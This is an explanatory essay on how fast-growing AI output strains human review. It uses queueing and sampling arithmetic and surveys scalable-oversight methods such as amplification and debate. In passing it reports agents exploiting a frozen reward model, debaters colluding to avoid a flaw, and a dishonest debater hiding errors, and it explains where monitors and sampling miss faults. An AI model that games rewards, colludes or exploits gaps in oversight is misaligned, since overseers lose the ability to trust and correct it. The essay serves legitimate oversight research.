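# AI output beyond human checking capacity: machine throughput in data analysis and simulation, and the future of human review

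## Per-item review and why output volume threatens it

Human review of AI output means that a person examines the output before anyone acts on it. Software companies, armies and scientific journals all depend on some form of it, because AI systems make mistakes that a competent person can often catch. Review works only while people can keep up, and in some kinds of data analysis they fell behind years ago. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar Technologies, a satellite-imaging company, told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. The figure appears in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer on the US military's AI-assisted targeting software. If the estimate is right, Maxar would have needed about 31,000 analysts, working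 every day, to look at everything its satellites photographed, and its fleet has grown since then.

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to CSIS, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched any of the footage. The military brought in AI to work through the backlog. Image-recognition software first labels objects of interest, and analysts then check the labels. This helps a great deal, but the labels are also output, and someone has to decide how many of them to check. Cameras created that backlog, but AI systems now produce code, plans and simulated battles in similar quantities.

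An item is a unit of machine output that a person could review separately, such as a labelled target, a proposed program change or a single simulation run. Throughput is the number of items that a machine produces, or that people check, in a given time.

### Reading speed against generation speed

For text, the gap is easy to estimate. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and put the average silent reading speed of adults at 238 words a minute for English non-fiction. Most adults fall between 175 and 300. On the machine side, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a benchmarking company's page on one of the strongest public models, gives an output speed of 103 tokens a second. A token is the fragment of text that a language model produces at each step. If one token is worth about three quarters of an English word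 (an assumption, though a common one), then:

103 tokens × 60 seconds × 0.75 ≈ 4,600 words a minute

4,600 ÷ 238 ≈ 19

The model writes about 19 times as fast as an average adult reads, or between 15 and 26 times for most adults. The conversion from tokens to words is at least plausible, since Artificial Analysis equates a million tokens with about 1,500 A4 pages, which would come to 500 words a page. The model could write those pages in 2.7 hours, but an average adult would need 52 hours to read them, more than a working week. A fast mode, which runs up to 2.5 times as fast according to Anthropic's own product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, would push the ratio towards 50.

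However, the same model takes about 232 seconds to begin its answer because it reasons first. Including that wait, a 1,000-word answer takes about 245 seconds to arrive and 252 seconds to read. One person with one chat window can therefore keep pace as long as the answers stay short. Reviewers fall behind when outputs are long or when many copies of the model run at once.

In another respect, the ratio overstates how fast people can review. The figure of 238 words a minute is for reading ordinary prose, but a reviewer also has to compare a claim with its source, or work out what a piece of code does when its input is malformed. A reviewer who falls behind can't simply read faster. Brysbaert found no evidence that readers have faster "gears" to shift into, apart from the change from reading to scanning, so a reviewer under pressure scans or skips material.

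The number of copies of an AI agent running at once matters more than the speed of any one copy. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little or no prompting along the way. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) of the research group Epoch AI used chip sales and an index of chip performance to estimate how much agent work the world's AI hardware could run. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. As an illustration, if a team can review everything its agents produce today, their output grows in line with this capacity, and the team hires nobody, it could review 22% of the output after one year. It could review less than 5% after two years if growth continued at the same pace.

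Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, projected that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could support enough agents built on today's most capable models to supply the working hours of about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, if the agents ran nonstop. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. If they all left their jobs to review agents, each would have 1.4 to 7 full-time workloads to check, and agents often do more in an hour than a person does.

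These projections are of capacity, and actual output could be lower. Delays in building data centres could limit the available hardware, and Li and Bye acknowledge that demand may not grow fast enough to use it all. Much of what agents produce, such as discarded drafts, also needs no separate review. But even if the forecast is ten times too high, most organisations could still have more output than their staff can read.

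### What counts as review

Per-item review means that a person examines every item before it takes effect. Most people picture this when they hear that a human "approves" what an AI system does. The review is meaningful if the reviewer has the time, information, skill and authority to find a bad item and stop it, and nominal if someone approves items but would not have stopped a bad one.

Real and nominal review can leave identical paperwork, with the same name, date and tick in the box. Telling them apart takes evidence from outside the approval record. The most direct way to get it is to plant items with known faults in the queue and count how many the reviewer stops. If the faulty items pass about as often as they would with no reviewer, the review is nominal, even if the reviewer feels conscientious.

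Timing is easier to check, but it can only reveal inattention, not confirm attention. An average reader needs more than twelve minutes for a 3,000-word plan, so an approval after forty seconds shows that the reviewer did not read it, while an approval after half an hour shows very little. Rejection rates are even harder to interpret, since a reviewer who never rejects anything may be inattentive or may be looking at excellent work. A separate test of the reviewer's authority is whether a rejection has ever stopped something when stopping it was expensive.

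A different approach is to question the people who signed off on the work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose this for companies that use AI to develop AI, in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, give the responsible staff short notice, and question them for perhaps ninety minutes, much like a thesis defence. Staff could use AI tools to navigate the work but not to produce answers. The auditors would look for signs that the staff understood the work when they approved it, rather than only after studying for the audit. A failed audit would halt any release that depended on the work.

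No AI company has yet piloted the scheme. A pass would show that the conditions for meaningful review were present but, unlike a test with planted errors, would not show that the review caught anything, because a team can explain its design fluently and still miss the one bad line in it.

The distinction matters in practice because rules and metrics tend to refer to approval without specifying its quality. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, issued a consensus statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A company could meet the approval requirement by having someone click a button. Anthropic reported that as of August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that the AI completes most of a task and a person supervises, corrects and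 approves. Bodkin and colleagues, who consider approval without comprehension meaningless, point out that this definition doesn't require the person to understand what they approve.

A reviewer who runs a reliable mechanical test can stop a bad item without understanding how the item works, much as a customs officer can stop a parcel based on an X-ray. But the reviewer does need to understand what the test does and doesn't cover.

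### Too much to check, or too hard to check

People often confuse two problems. One is having too much output to check, when a competent person could judge any single item but nobody could judge them all. For example, a trained analyst can recognise a vehicle in one of Maxar's images, but there are too many images for analysts to examine. The other is output that is too hard to check, when the available reviewers could not reliably judge even one item given a month. An example would be a strategy built on reasoning that no expert can follow.

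To tell whether a review problem is one of volume or difficulty, we can ask whether a thousand more reviewers, each as skilled as the present ones, would solve it. They would solve a problem of volume, but a problem of difficulty would baffle them as much as everyone else.

An organisation needs to know whether it has too many items to review or items its reviewers cannot judge, because a remedy for one problem can be useless against the other. Checking a random sample makes sense when there are too many easy items. It doesn't help when reviewers cannot tell good items from bad, since they will misjudge the sample just as they would have misjudged the whole. A tool that lets a reviewer understand a baffling item after an hour of study is useful if there are five such items a week, but almost useless if there are fifty thousand.

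The research field that deals with both problems is called scalable oversight. Broadly, it looks for methods that let limited human effort supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues defined the problem, in Bodkin and colleagues' paraphrase, as using limited amounts of human oversight effectively to align the training of AI models. That definition centres on scarcity, because human attention is expensive and training needs a lot of it, even if the system being trained is no cleverer than people. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues used the term for the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task calls for. Here the limit is the supervisor's ability, so the problem would remain even if the system produced very little output.

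Bodkin and colleagues say the volume of AI output is in danger of overwhelming human oversight long before AI can produce work that experts cannot understand. They add that they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output such as code and experiments.

Some of their evidence is ambiguous testimony from inside the AI companies. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. That could be because there is too much of it, but it could equally be because he has come to trust the model or because the code has become hard to follow.

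The arithmetic above provides a better argument for their claim. A system needs only speed and copies to produce more than reviewers can check, and money can buy both, but producing work that experts can't follow takes ability that nobody may have built yet. A mediocre model can therefore overwhelm reviewers years before any model baffles experts. More efficient models make the volume problem worse because the same hardware can run more copies. Li and Bye estimate that the chips produced through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model. The claim looks right for routine work, where an ordinary specialist can judge a single item, but it is much less secure for work at the edge of a field, where perhaps a dozen people could judge one.

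The two problems also make each other worse. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation takes over routine work and leaves a person to watch it and step in when it fails, but a person who no longer does the work gradually loses the skill needed to watch it. High output volume could erode reviewers' skill in the same way. Someone who skips most of this month's changes to a system knows the system less well next month, so changes that were once easy to judge become hard. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks for no apparent reason, followed by the realisation that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

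### Four possible answers

An organisation with more output than its reviewers can handle could keep per-item review by running fewer agents, or by limiting their output to what people can properly check. This would protect the quality of review but slow the organisation down, and its competitors may not accept the same delay. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, and companies usually look for ways to remove bottlenecks.

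The organisation could instead let most items through and have people review a sample, whose size it can choose. Some bad items would then take effect without anyone having seen them, which is tolerable for a mislabelled photograph in an archive but much less so for an air strike. Whether this is acceptable depends on how rare the bad items are and how much damage one of them does.

Checking can grow as fast as production only if an automated reviewer, meaning a program or another AI model, does it. Some developers already work this way. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote in 2026 that staff had no real choice but to have a second copy of the company's model read what the first had produced. Bodkin and colleagues see no reason to accept AI review as adequate without research breakthroughs that nobody has yet made. The value of AI review depends mainly on whether the reviewer's mistakes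 are independent of the producer's. Two copies of one model may well share a blind spot, in which case the second copy's check adds very little.

The remaining answer is for people to review the system that generates the outputs, along with its specification, rather than each output. The specification states precisely what an output must satisfy, and a machine would test each item against it. Human effort would then no longer grow with the number of items, because one specification can cover a million of them. But a mistake in the specification would also apply to every item, and the machine's tests would not catch it.

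## How much people can check, and what a sample can show

Whether an organisation has to choose among these four answers depends on its load, which compares the checking work that arrives with the time reviewers have for it. If λ items arrive per hour, each takes s hours to check, and m reviewers share the work, then:

load = λs / m

At a load of 0.8, reviewers are busy 80% of the time. Above 1, work arrives faster than they can finish it, so the backlog keeps growing.

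Just below 1, reviewers keep up on average, but the queue still gets long. Items arrive unevenly, and nobody can save up idle time: a reviewer with nothing to do at ten o'clock can't use those minutes in the rush at eleven. For one reviewer and randomly timed arrivals, a standard result of queueing theory is:

average wait = load / (1 − load) × (1 + v) / 2 × s

Here v measures how much checking times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). If checks average five minutes and v is 1, an item waits five minutes on average at a load of 0.5, 45 minutes at 0.9 and more than eight hours at 0.99. Large teams that share a queue have shorter waits at the same load, because the next item goes to whoever is free first, but their waits also grow without limit as the load approaches 1.

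*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies this formula to people who review AI drafts, and finds that AI help can lengthen a queue even when it reduces the average time per task. In the paper's illustrative case, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, reviewing a draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that takes more than two hours to repair. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, but each long repair delays every task behind it. If one task arrives every two hours, tasks wait about 42 minutes, compared with 33 without AI. AI help shortens the wait only once tasks arrive faster than about three every four hours. The checking time s therefore has to include later repairs, and an organisation that counts only the minutes spent on approval will underestimate its load.

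### Ten thousand items a day

Suppose an organisation's AI systems produce 10,000 items a day and each takes five minutes to check. Checking them all would take about 833 hours a day. If a reviewer can do six hours of careful checking a day, the organisation would need 139 reviewers.

Even then, the team has almost no spare capacity. Each reviewer checks 72 items a day, so the full team can check 10,008, eight more than arrive. If one person is ill for a day, 64 items go unchecked, and the team needs eight working days to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If the organisation's volume grew that fast, it would need 639 reviewers.

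Now suppose it employs only 70, who can check 5,040 items a day. Something has to give way, and there are three candidates:

- **Waiting time.** The backlog grows by 4,960 items a day. After 20 working days, a new item has almost 20 more to wait.
- **Time per item.** Reviewers spend two and a half minutes on each item instead of five.
- **Coverage.** Reviewers check half the items properly and the rest take effect unseen.

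Shorter checks are much harder to notice than a growing backlog, because every item still gets an approval. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on limiting what enters human review, cites evidence from patent offices on the effects of shorter checks. After promotions that cut the hours allowed per application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, since promotion usually goes to experienced examiners.

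Coverage can also fall in the wrong places. Bartolucci and Vivo asked how a sensible reviewer would choose which drafts to check when every minute of checking delays the rest of the queue. In their model, the reviewer checks a draft only if the apparent chance of an error is above a threshold:

threshold = θ / (κK)

θ is the cost of the delay that a unit of checking time causes, κ is how quickly checking reduces the risk, and K is the loss if an error escapes. Congestion raises θ, and with it the threshold. When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common in one illustration, the threshold rose from about 11% to 33%, so the reviewer waved through drafts with nearly a one-in-three chance of being wrong. The percentages depend on parameters they chose for illustration. But the result doesn't require laziness or misplaced trust in the machine, so telling reviewers to be more careful would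 not fix it.

### What a random sample can show

An organisation that can't check everything can choose items at random and draw conclusions about the rest. If a share p of all items is bad, the chance that n random checks include at least one bad item is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A random sample of 300 items has a 95% chance of including at least one bad item if one in 100 is bad, a 26% chance if one in 1,000 is, and a 3% chance if one in 10,000 is.

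The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate when a sample is clean. If 300 random checks turn up no errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would have produced a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Dividing three by the number of checks gives the approximate limit. Drug-safety specialists use this shortcut for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug-safety evidence, points out that a side effect's absence from a trial does not show that the drug never causes it.

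In the example, 300 checks take 25 hours, which is about four reviewers' work instead of 139. But a 1% error rate would still mean about 100 bad items a day among the 10,000. The sample would contain only about three of them, and the other 97 would take effect unless the organisation held the whole batch until the sample was checked. Finding those three is most useful when the errors have a common cause, such as a faulty template, because someone can then search for the rest.

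All this assumes that reviewers recognise a bad item when they see one. If they catch only half, a clean sample of 300 supports an upper bound of 2%, or 200 bad items in 10,000.

300 clean checks support the same 1% bound on the error rate for ten thousand items or ten million, but the number of bad items that the bound allows rises from 100 to 100,000. To keep that number at 100, the organisation has to check about 3% of all items, so checking has to grow in proportion to volume. Whether the error rate or the number of bad items matters depends on the harm. A constant error rate is acceptable for a search engine, but a drug regulator cares how many people its mistakes injure. Naito calculates that if AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

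Sampling works worst when only one item is catastrophic. If that item is one of the 10,000, the chance of finding it equals the share of items checked, so a 95% chance takes 9,500 checks. That would need 132 reviewers, only seven fewer than checking everything. Repeating the sample does not help much either. If one catastrophic item appeared every day and reviewers checked 300 items a day, they would need 99 working days for a 95% chance of finding even one, and by then about 96 catastrophic items would have taken effect.

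Few checks work better than a small random sample when errors are common and reversible, but such a sample offers almost no protection when a single bad item does permanent harm.

### Choosing which items to check

Reviewers can improve on a random sample by checking the items that look most dangerous. Suppose software scores the 10,000 items and flags 500, and a bad item has an 80% chance of being among them. Reviewers check all 500, plus 300 chosen at random from the other 9,500, which takes 67 hours. If there is only one catastrophic item, they have about an 81% chance of finding it, compared with 8% if they had checked 800 items at random.

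Nearly all of that gain comes from the assumed 80%. If the score is no better than chance at spotting catastrophic items, the figure falls back to 8%. If such items tend to look safe, perhaps because they are unlike anything the software has processed before, it can be as low as 3%. The organisation can't easily tell which case applies, because a score's record on common errors doesn't show much about how well it detects errors that have hardly ever occurred. The 300 random checks test the score to some extent, but even if they find no bad items, there could still be about 95 among those the score passed.

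People can also evade a fixed rule. Bartolucci and Vivo note that those who learn which cases get little scrutiny can aim just below the threshold, as happens in fraud and content moderation. They suggest making some inspections random, so that no item is certain to escape.

Sorting items by the harm they could do is often safer than sorting them by how likely they are to be wrong. If K, the loss from an escaped error, is a thousand times larger, the threshold in the formula is a thousand times lower, and reviewers should check practically everything of that kind. The stakes are often obvious before anyone looks for a mistake, since deleting a customer database can do far more harm than drafting an email. An organisation could fully review every irreversible action and sample the rest. This plan fails if the irreversible actions alone exceed review capacity, or if harmless-looking items combine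 into something harmful.

### Does overload make the work itself worse?

The discussion so far takes the error rate as given. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that overloaded review also changes what people submit. The paper is about scientific publishing and starts with the same load formula in different symbols. Verification pressure (Λ) is the number of claims arriving, times the effort needed to check one decisively, divided by checking capacity. Up to Λ = 1, reviewers check every claim. Above that, they check a share q = 1/Λ and judge the rest by surface signs such as benchmark scores or polished writing.

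Each author has one unit of effort and puts a part e into substance and the rest into appearance. The author's payoff is:

f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e)

The function f is the reward for substance, which rises with effort but at a diminishing rate. γ is how well appearance pays when nobody checks. An author will shift effort towards appearance until the last bit of substance pays as well as the same effort spent on polish. Theorem 4.4 of the paper concerns the extreme case. Writing f′(0) for the return on the very first bit of substantive effort, authors put no effort at all into substance if:

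(1 − q)γ ≥ f′(0)

Suppose, for example, that f(e) = 2e − e² and γ = 3, which are invented values. Authors then devote all their effort to substance at Λ = 1, half at Λ = 1.5, and a quarter at Λ = 2. At Λ = 3 they devote none, even though reviewers still check a third of papers properly.

The theorem follows from its assumptions, but You and colleagues go further and call collapse a "mathematical inevitability" if checking capacity stays fixed while claims multiply and appearance becomes easier to fake. The last condition matters more than they suggest. If γ is less than f′(0), effort on substance never reaches zero, even if reviewers check nothing. With γ = 1.5 in the example, authors always keep at least a quarter of their effort on substance, however many papers arrive. So a flood of submissions can't cause a complete collapse by itself. Faking also has to become more rewarding relative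 to real work, and AI makes some real work easier too.

Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, model a journal that encourages substantive work only if the weight its reviewers give presentation, relative to substance, stays below a threshold. The threshold falls as presentation becomes easier, so a harmless review process can become harmful even if its reviewers don't change their behavior. This also supports the worry about incentives, though they assume that scientific judgment takes as much effort as before, and they present that assumption as a benchmark rather than a forecast.

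The payoff in Theorem 4.4 also contains no penalty, so an author whose empty paper fails a check just gains nothing from the polish. Suppose instead that a failed check reduces the author's payoff by P for a paper with no substance, and by proportionally less for a better one. With q at one third and P = 3, effort on substance then rises from zero to a half. Checking only 3% of papers would also prevent a complete collapse in that effort if P were above about 30. Small samples can therefore deter bad work even though they catch little of it. You and colleagues recommend random audits of accepted papers, but audits deter only authors who expect to be around for the penalty.

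Two further assumptions are doubtful. The first is that checks fall on papers at random. Real committees direct some of their attention to where they expect trouble, which the paper itself lists as a limitation. The second is that a check reveals a paper's true value exactly, which is optimistic in any field where experts disagree.

The part of the argument about queues applies directly to AI output inside a company, but the part about incentives applies only where somebody gains from having items accepted, as when a programmer's bonus depends on the number of changes merged.

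You and colleagues hold reviewing capacity fixed, but reviewers can also stop volunteering. In *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), reviewers volunteer more time when they expect it to establish more knowledge. Easier production lets weak researchers imitate the ambitious projects of strong ones, so editors find it harder to direct attention to the best work. As production keeps getting easier, both reviewer time and verified knowledge eventually stop growing and may decline, even under the best possible editorial policy. This would not happen if editors could see quality directly.

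The data Achim cites are more consistent with flat reviewing capacity than with shrinking capacity. In one large submission system, people accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, but the number of invitations more than doubled, so total acceptances must have stayed about the same or risen slightly.

### The case for limiting what comes in

Naito starts from a similar inequality. Review can be substantive only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of submissions, L the reviewer time each one needs, and C the reviewer time available. Naito argues that if the total load V × L grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity grows by a constant amount, load must eventually overtake capacity, however much slack there was at the start.

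The important difference between remedies is then how long each one delays overload. If load grows 30% a year and capacity would otherwise stay flat, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years. A one-time, permanent 95% cut in load delays it by 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate nearly doubles whatever time remains. Growth of 30% is plausible, since Springer Nature, a large scientific publisher, reported that submissions rose by more than that in 2025.

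Naito therefore proposes to limit what enters review without judging its content. Each verified person could make a set number of submissions at no extra cost, much as some preprint servers already cap submissions. Unusually long or complex submissions would cost extra, based on features a computer can count, such as pages and patent claims. Reviewers would work no more than a fixed number of hours.

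The hours limit protects the quality of each review but doesn't remove the excess demand. If demand keeps growing by a constant percentage, either the backlog grows forever or the share of submissions admitted falls towards zero. In Naito's simulations, which draw growth rates at random from assumed ranges, the full scheme postpones overload from year five to year eight in the median case. By year 20, more than 90% of demand is beyond capacity with or without the scheme. The advantage also disappears in most runs if people learn to evade the complexity charge within about six years. Naito therefore describes the scheme as a way to delay overload.

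L is the weakest input, because the results depend heavily on it and Naito has no direct evidence that submissions are getting slower to review. If L stays constant, the limit on submissions keeps load within capacity for all 30 simulated years, while adding reviewers alone fails in 94.5% of runs. Measuring review time per item for a few years would reduce this uncertainty more than any further simulation.

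The scheme is for institutions that anyone can submit to, such as patent offices and journals. A company that reviews its own agents' output can control V directly by running fewer agents. It needs no identity checks or waiting periods, and nobody loses a right of access.

### If checking speeds up too

Both arguments depend on checking capacity growing more slowly than output. In Naito's mathematics, load never overtakes capacity if capacity also grows by a constant percentage at least as high as load's. In the peer-review model, Λ then stays at or below 1, reviewers check everything, and authors have no reason to fake. This is the solution that You and colleagues favour, with AI rerunning experiments and testing code instead of writing opinions about papers.

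The number of automated reviewers could grow that fast, because they run on the same hardware as the agents whose work they check. An organisation would only have to set aside a fixed share of its computing power for them.

Naito objects that an unreliable checker needs checking too, and that where a person is accountable, the chain must end with a human reviewer who has limited time. That is right if the person must vouch for every item. But testing a checker takes much less work than repeating all its checks, and the human effort is the same at any volume. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 items are bad. If people plant 300 faulty items and the automated reviewer catches them all, then by the same rule as before, it probably misses fewer than 1% of such faults, so at most about one bad item a day would get through instead of 100.

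Automated review tested with planted faults works only if those faults resemble real ones and the reviewer can tell good work from bad. Faster review doesn't guarantee either condition. Bichler and Gopal describe a journal founded by AI agents in which referees working only from the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of 16 corrected versions. Such a referee would give an editor almost no help in telling sound papers from flawed ones, however many it read.

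Adding automated reviewers helps less if they notice the same things. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors will both miss 4% if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss the same ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study in which 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, found that the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers. The overlap is only partial, but a panel of AI reviewers would still bring less variety than one might expect from its size.

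Faster checking may also attract more work. Bartolucci and Vivo note that AI can make requests easier to submit and so draw marginal cases into the queue. Automated error checks do not remove papers that are correct but unimportant, and in Bichler and Gopal's model these papers still take up the time of the people who judge significance.

Even a good automated reviewer sends some items to people. Suppose it catches practically all of the 100 bad items in the example and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. People then have about 300 items a day to check instead of 10,000, and checking those 300 takes 25 hours of work. If volume grew 4.6-fold every year and the flagged share stayed the same, the flagged items would again need 139 reviewers in a little over two years. To avoid that, the share of items sent to people would have to fall as fast as volume rises.

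## How scalable-oversight methods use human time

Researchers in scalable oversight try to save people's time by getting as much as possible out of each human judgement, rather than by sending people fewer items. They designed most of their methods for training AI systems, not for approving what those systems later produce.

In a common form of training, people score or compare a sample of a model's outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is then trained using those predictions, over many more attempts than anyone could read. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes such training methods from mechanisms that operate at inference time, while a trained model is in use, and that have to catch a particular false statement or harmful act. The human effort needed for training depends on how many judgements the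 model needs to learn from, whereas the effort needed for approval depends on how many items the model produces. If a company's output doubles, it has twice as many items to approve but may need no new training feedback.

### Judging tasks that are too big for one person

Ordinary feedback stops working when an output is too long or technical for a person to score. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification for such cases in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current AI model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer in one step. This makes it a slightly better assistant, which the person can use for slightly harder questions. Someone comparing two designs for a city's transit system might ask the copies about construction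 costs, likely delays and which neighbourhoods each design neglects, then read the short answers and decide how much each point matters, without reading the full designs.

Another model saves human time by learning to imitate how the person splits tasks and combines results, then generating most of the training data. On five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, training needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting procedure, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. If a person spent five minutes on each of 24,000 calls, the work would take 2,000 hours. The organisation with 10,000 items a day would spend about as many hours reviewing every item for two and a half days.

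However, a hand-written program split up the tasks in these experiments, and no person took part. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. They also expect such tasks to need many more calls.

In recursive reward modelling, a person judges an AI's output with help from other AIs. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of training an AI to write a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel for every round of feedback would take far too long, so the person would instead read a plot summary, a grammar check and an assessment of the characters from AI assistants. The assistants would have learned these narrower tasks from human feedback in the same way. With each generation of assistants, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation.

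Leike and colleagues don't estimate how many judgements this would take, and they list whether people can supply enough feedback as an open problem. They assume that judging a result is usually easier than producing it, but concede that this fails for a yes-or-no answer unless the system also explains it. Errors could also grow from one generation of assistants to the next, and if nobody thinks to evaluate some aspect of the novel, nothing constrains how the agent writes it. People also can't give all their feedback at the start. In tests with Atari games, agents that trained against a frozen reward model learned to exploit it, so their predicted scores rose while their real scores collapsed.

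The method in *Constitutional AI* (2022) requires people to read even less. People write a short list of principles, and a model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. AI comparisons of answers then replace all human labels for harmful content, so the main human judgement is how to word the principles. To change the objective, people edit the list instead of collecting new labels.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studies how a capable model learns from the labels of a less capable supervisor. In experiments the supervisor is usually a smaller model, but in the intended application it would be people. They would label the cases they can judge and hope the model follows their intentions in cases they can't. This can work because the strong model may correct some of the wrong labels and extend the right pattern to unlabelled cases. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency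 of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) calls these effects pseudo-label correction and coverage expansion.

Each label takes one judgement, so the number of judgements need not rise with later output. But poor labels limit the result. According to the theoretical analysis in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the supervisor must be accurate and its confidence must match its accuracy, and a strong model that trains for too long starts to learn the supervisor's mistakes. One way to get better labels is to combine several weak supervisors, as in *EnsemW2S* (2024).

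### One path through 10,000 endpoints

Debate is meant to reduce how much a human has to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which two AI models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and only the winner gets a reward. In one of the paper's examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about Alaska and Bali, because each debater has already chosen the point most likely to defeat the other.

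Suppose Alice's case for a plan rests on ten claims, each of these rests on ten others, and so on for four levels. The fourth level has 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 claims. In a debate, Bob denies one of the first ten claims, Alice defends it with the ten claims that support it, and Bob picks again. After Bob's fourth choice, the judge checks only the last claim he picked, having seen 40 of Alice's claims.

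If exactly one endpoint is false, a path chosen at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching it. Bob's path is more informative because he is looking for the flaw and wins if he finds it. If Bob is a strong opponent and the endpoint he leads the judge to is still true, that is evidence that the 9,999 unchecked endpoints are true too.

This inference depends on several conditions. The tree must be complete, so that every false claim has at least one false support. Otherwise, the plan could fail even if every endpoint were true. Bob must be able to recognise the false branch at every level, so he must be about as capable as Alice. He must also want to win, because two debaters who collude could avoid the flaw together. Finally, Alice must commit to her claims in advance. If she can change them depending on which branch Bob attacks, checking one path shows little about the others.

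Finally, the judge has to assess the endpoint correctly. Using several judges reduces random errors but not a bias they all share. Irving writes in an online comment that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, a subject on which "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". Irving and colleagues say debate requires that lying be harder than refuting a lie, and they leave it to experiments to show where this is true.

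If a simulation is deterministic, Alice can state its result and its state at the midpoint, Bob can say which half contains an error, and ten such halvings narrow 1,000 steps down to one. But if every step involves chance, a dishonest Alice can choose the chance outcomes that suit her. In a simulated battle, she could have a hundred missiles in a row miss, and the judge would find nothing wrong with any single step, because any one missile may plausibly miss. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols that can handle random systems and keep the honest debater's computation manageable. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, although the judge doesn't have to read it all.

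More recent theory measures the judge's reading directly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, let Alice write down every step of a computation and Bob point to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and checks that step. For a computation of s steps, the number of bits that the judge must read is at most:

log₂(s) + 3

This comes to about 17 bits for 10,000 steps and 27 bits for ten million, so a thousandfold increase in computation adds ten bits to what the judge must read. The result assumes all-powerful debaters, and bits don't translate into minutes, since a single step could take an expert an afternoon to check. But the result does show that the judge need not be limited by the size of an argument.

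### When neither debater can find the flaw

Real debaters may fail to find a false endpoint that all-powerful debaters could always find. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

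They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number built to be extremely hard to factor. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but to say which, he would need information about the factors that nobody knows how to compute.

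Bob would be in the same position in the tree of 10,000 endpoints if he knew that the plan was unsound but could say only that each endpoint had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the bad one. The judge can't rule in his favour on that basis, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound plan. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate is trustworthy only where random checking would also find a flaw, either because the argument is small or because it stays correct unless many of its parts fail. They think many important decisions can't be justified with such arguments.

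In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) reply with a protocol in which Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's supports is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then chooses which support to debate next and must claim that Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. If one of ten supports is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only a tenth. If she hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, his estimate is off by at most a hundredth. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains very little by hiding the flaw.

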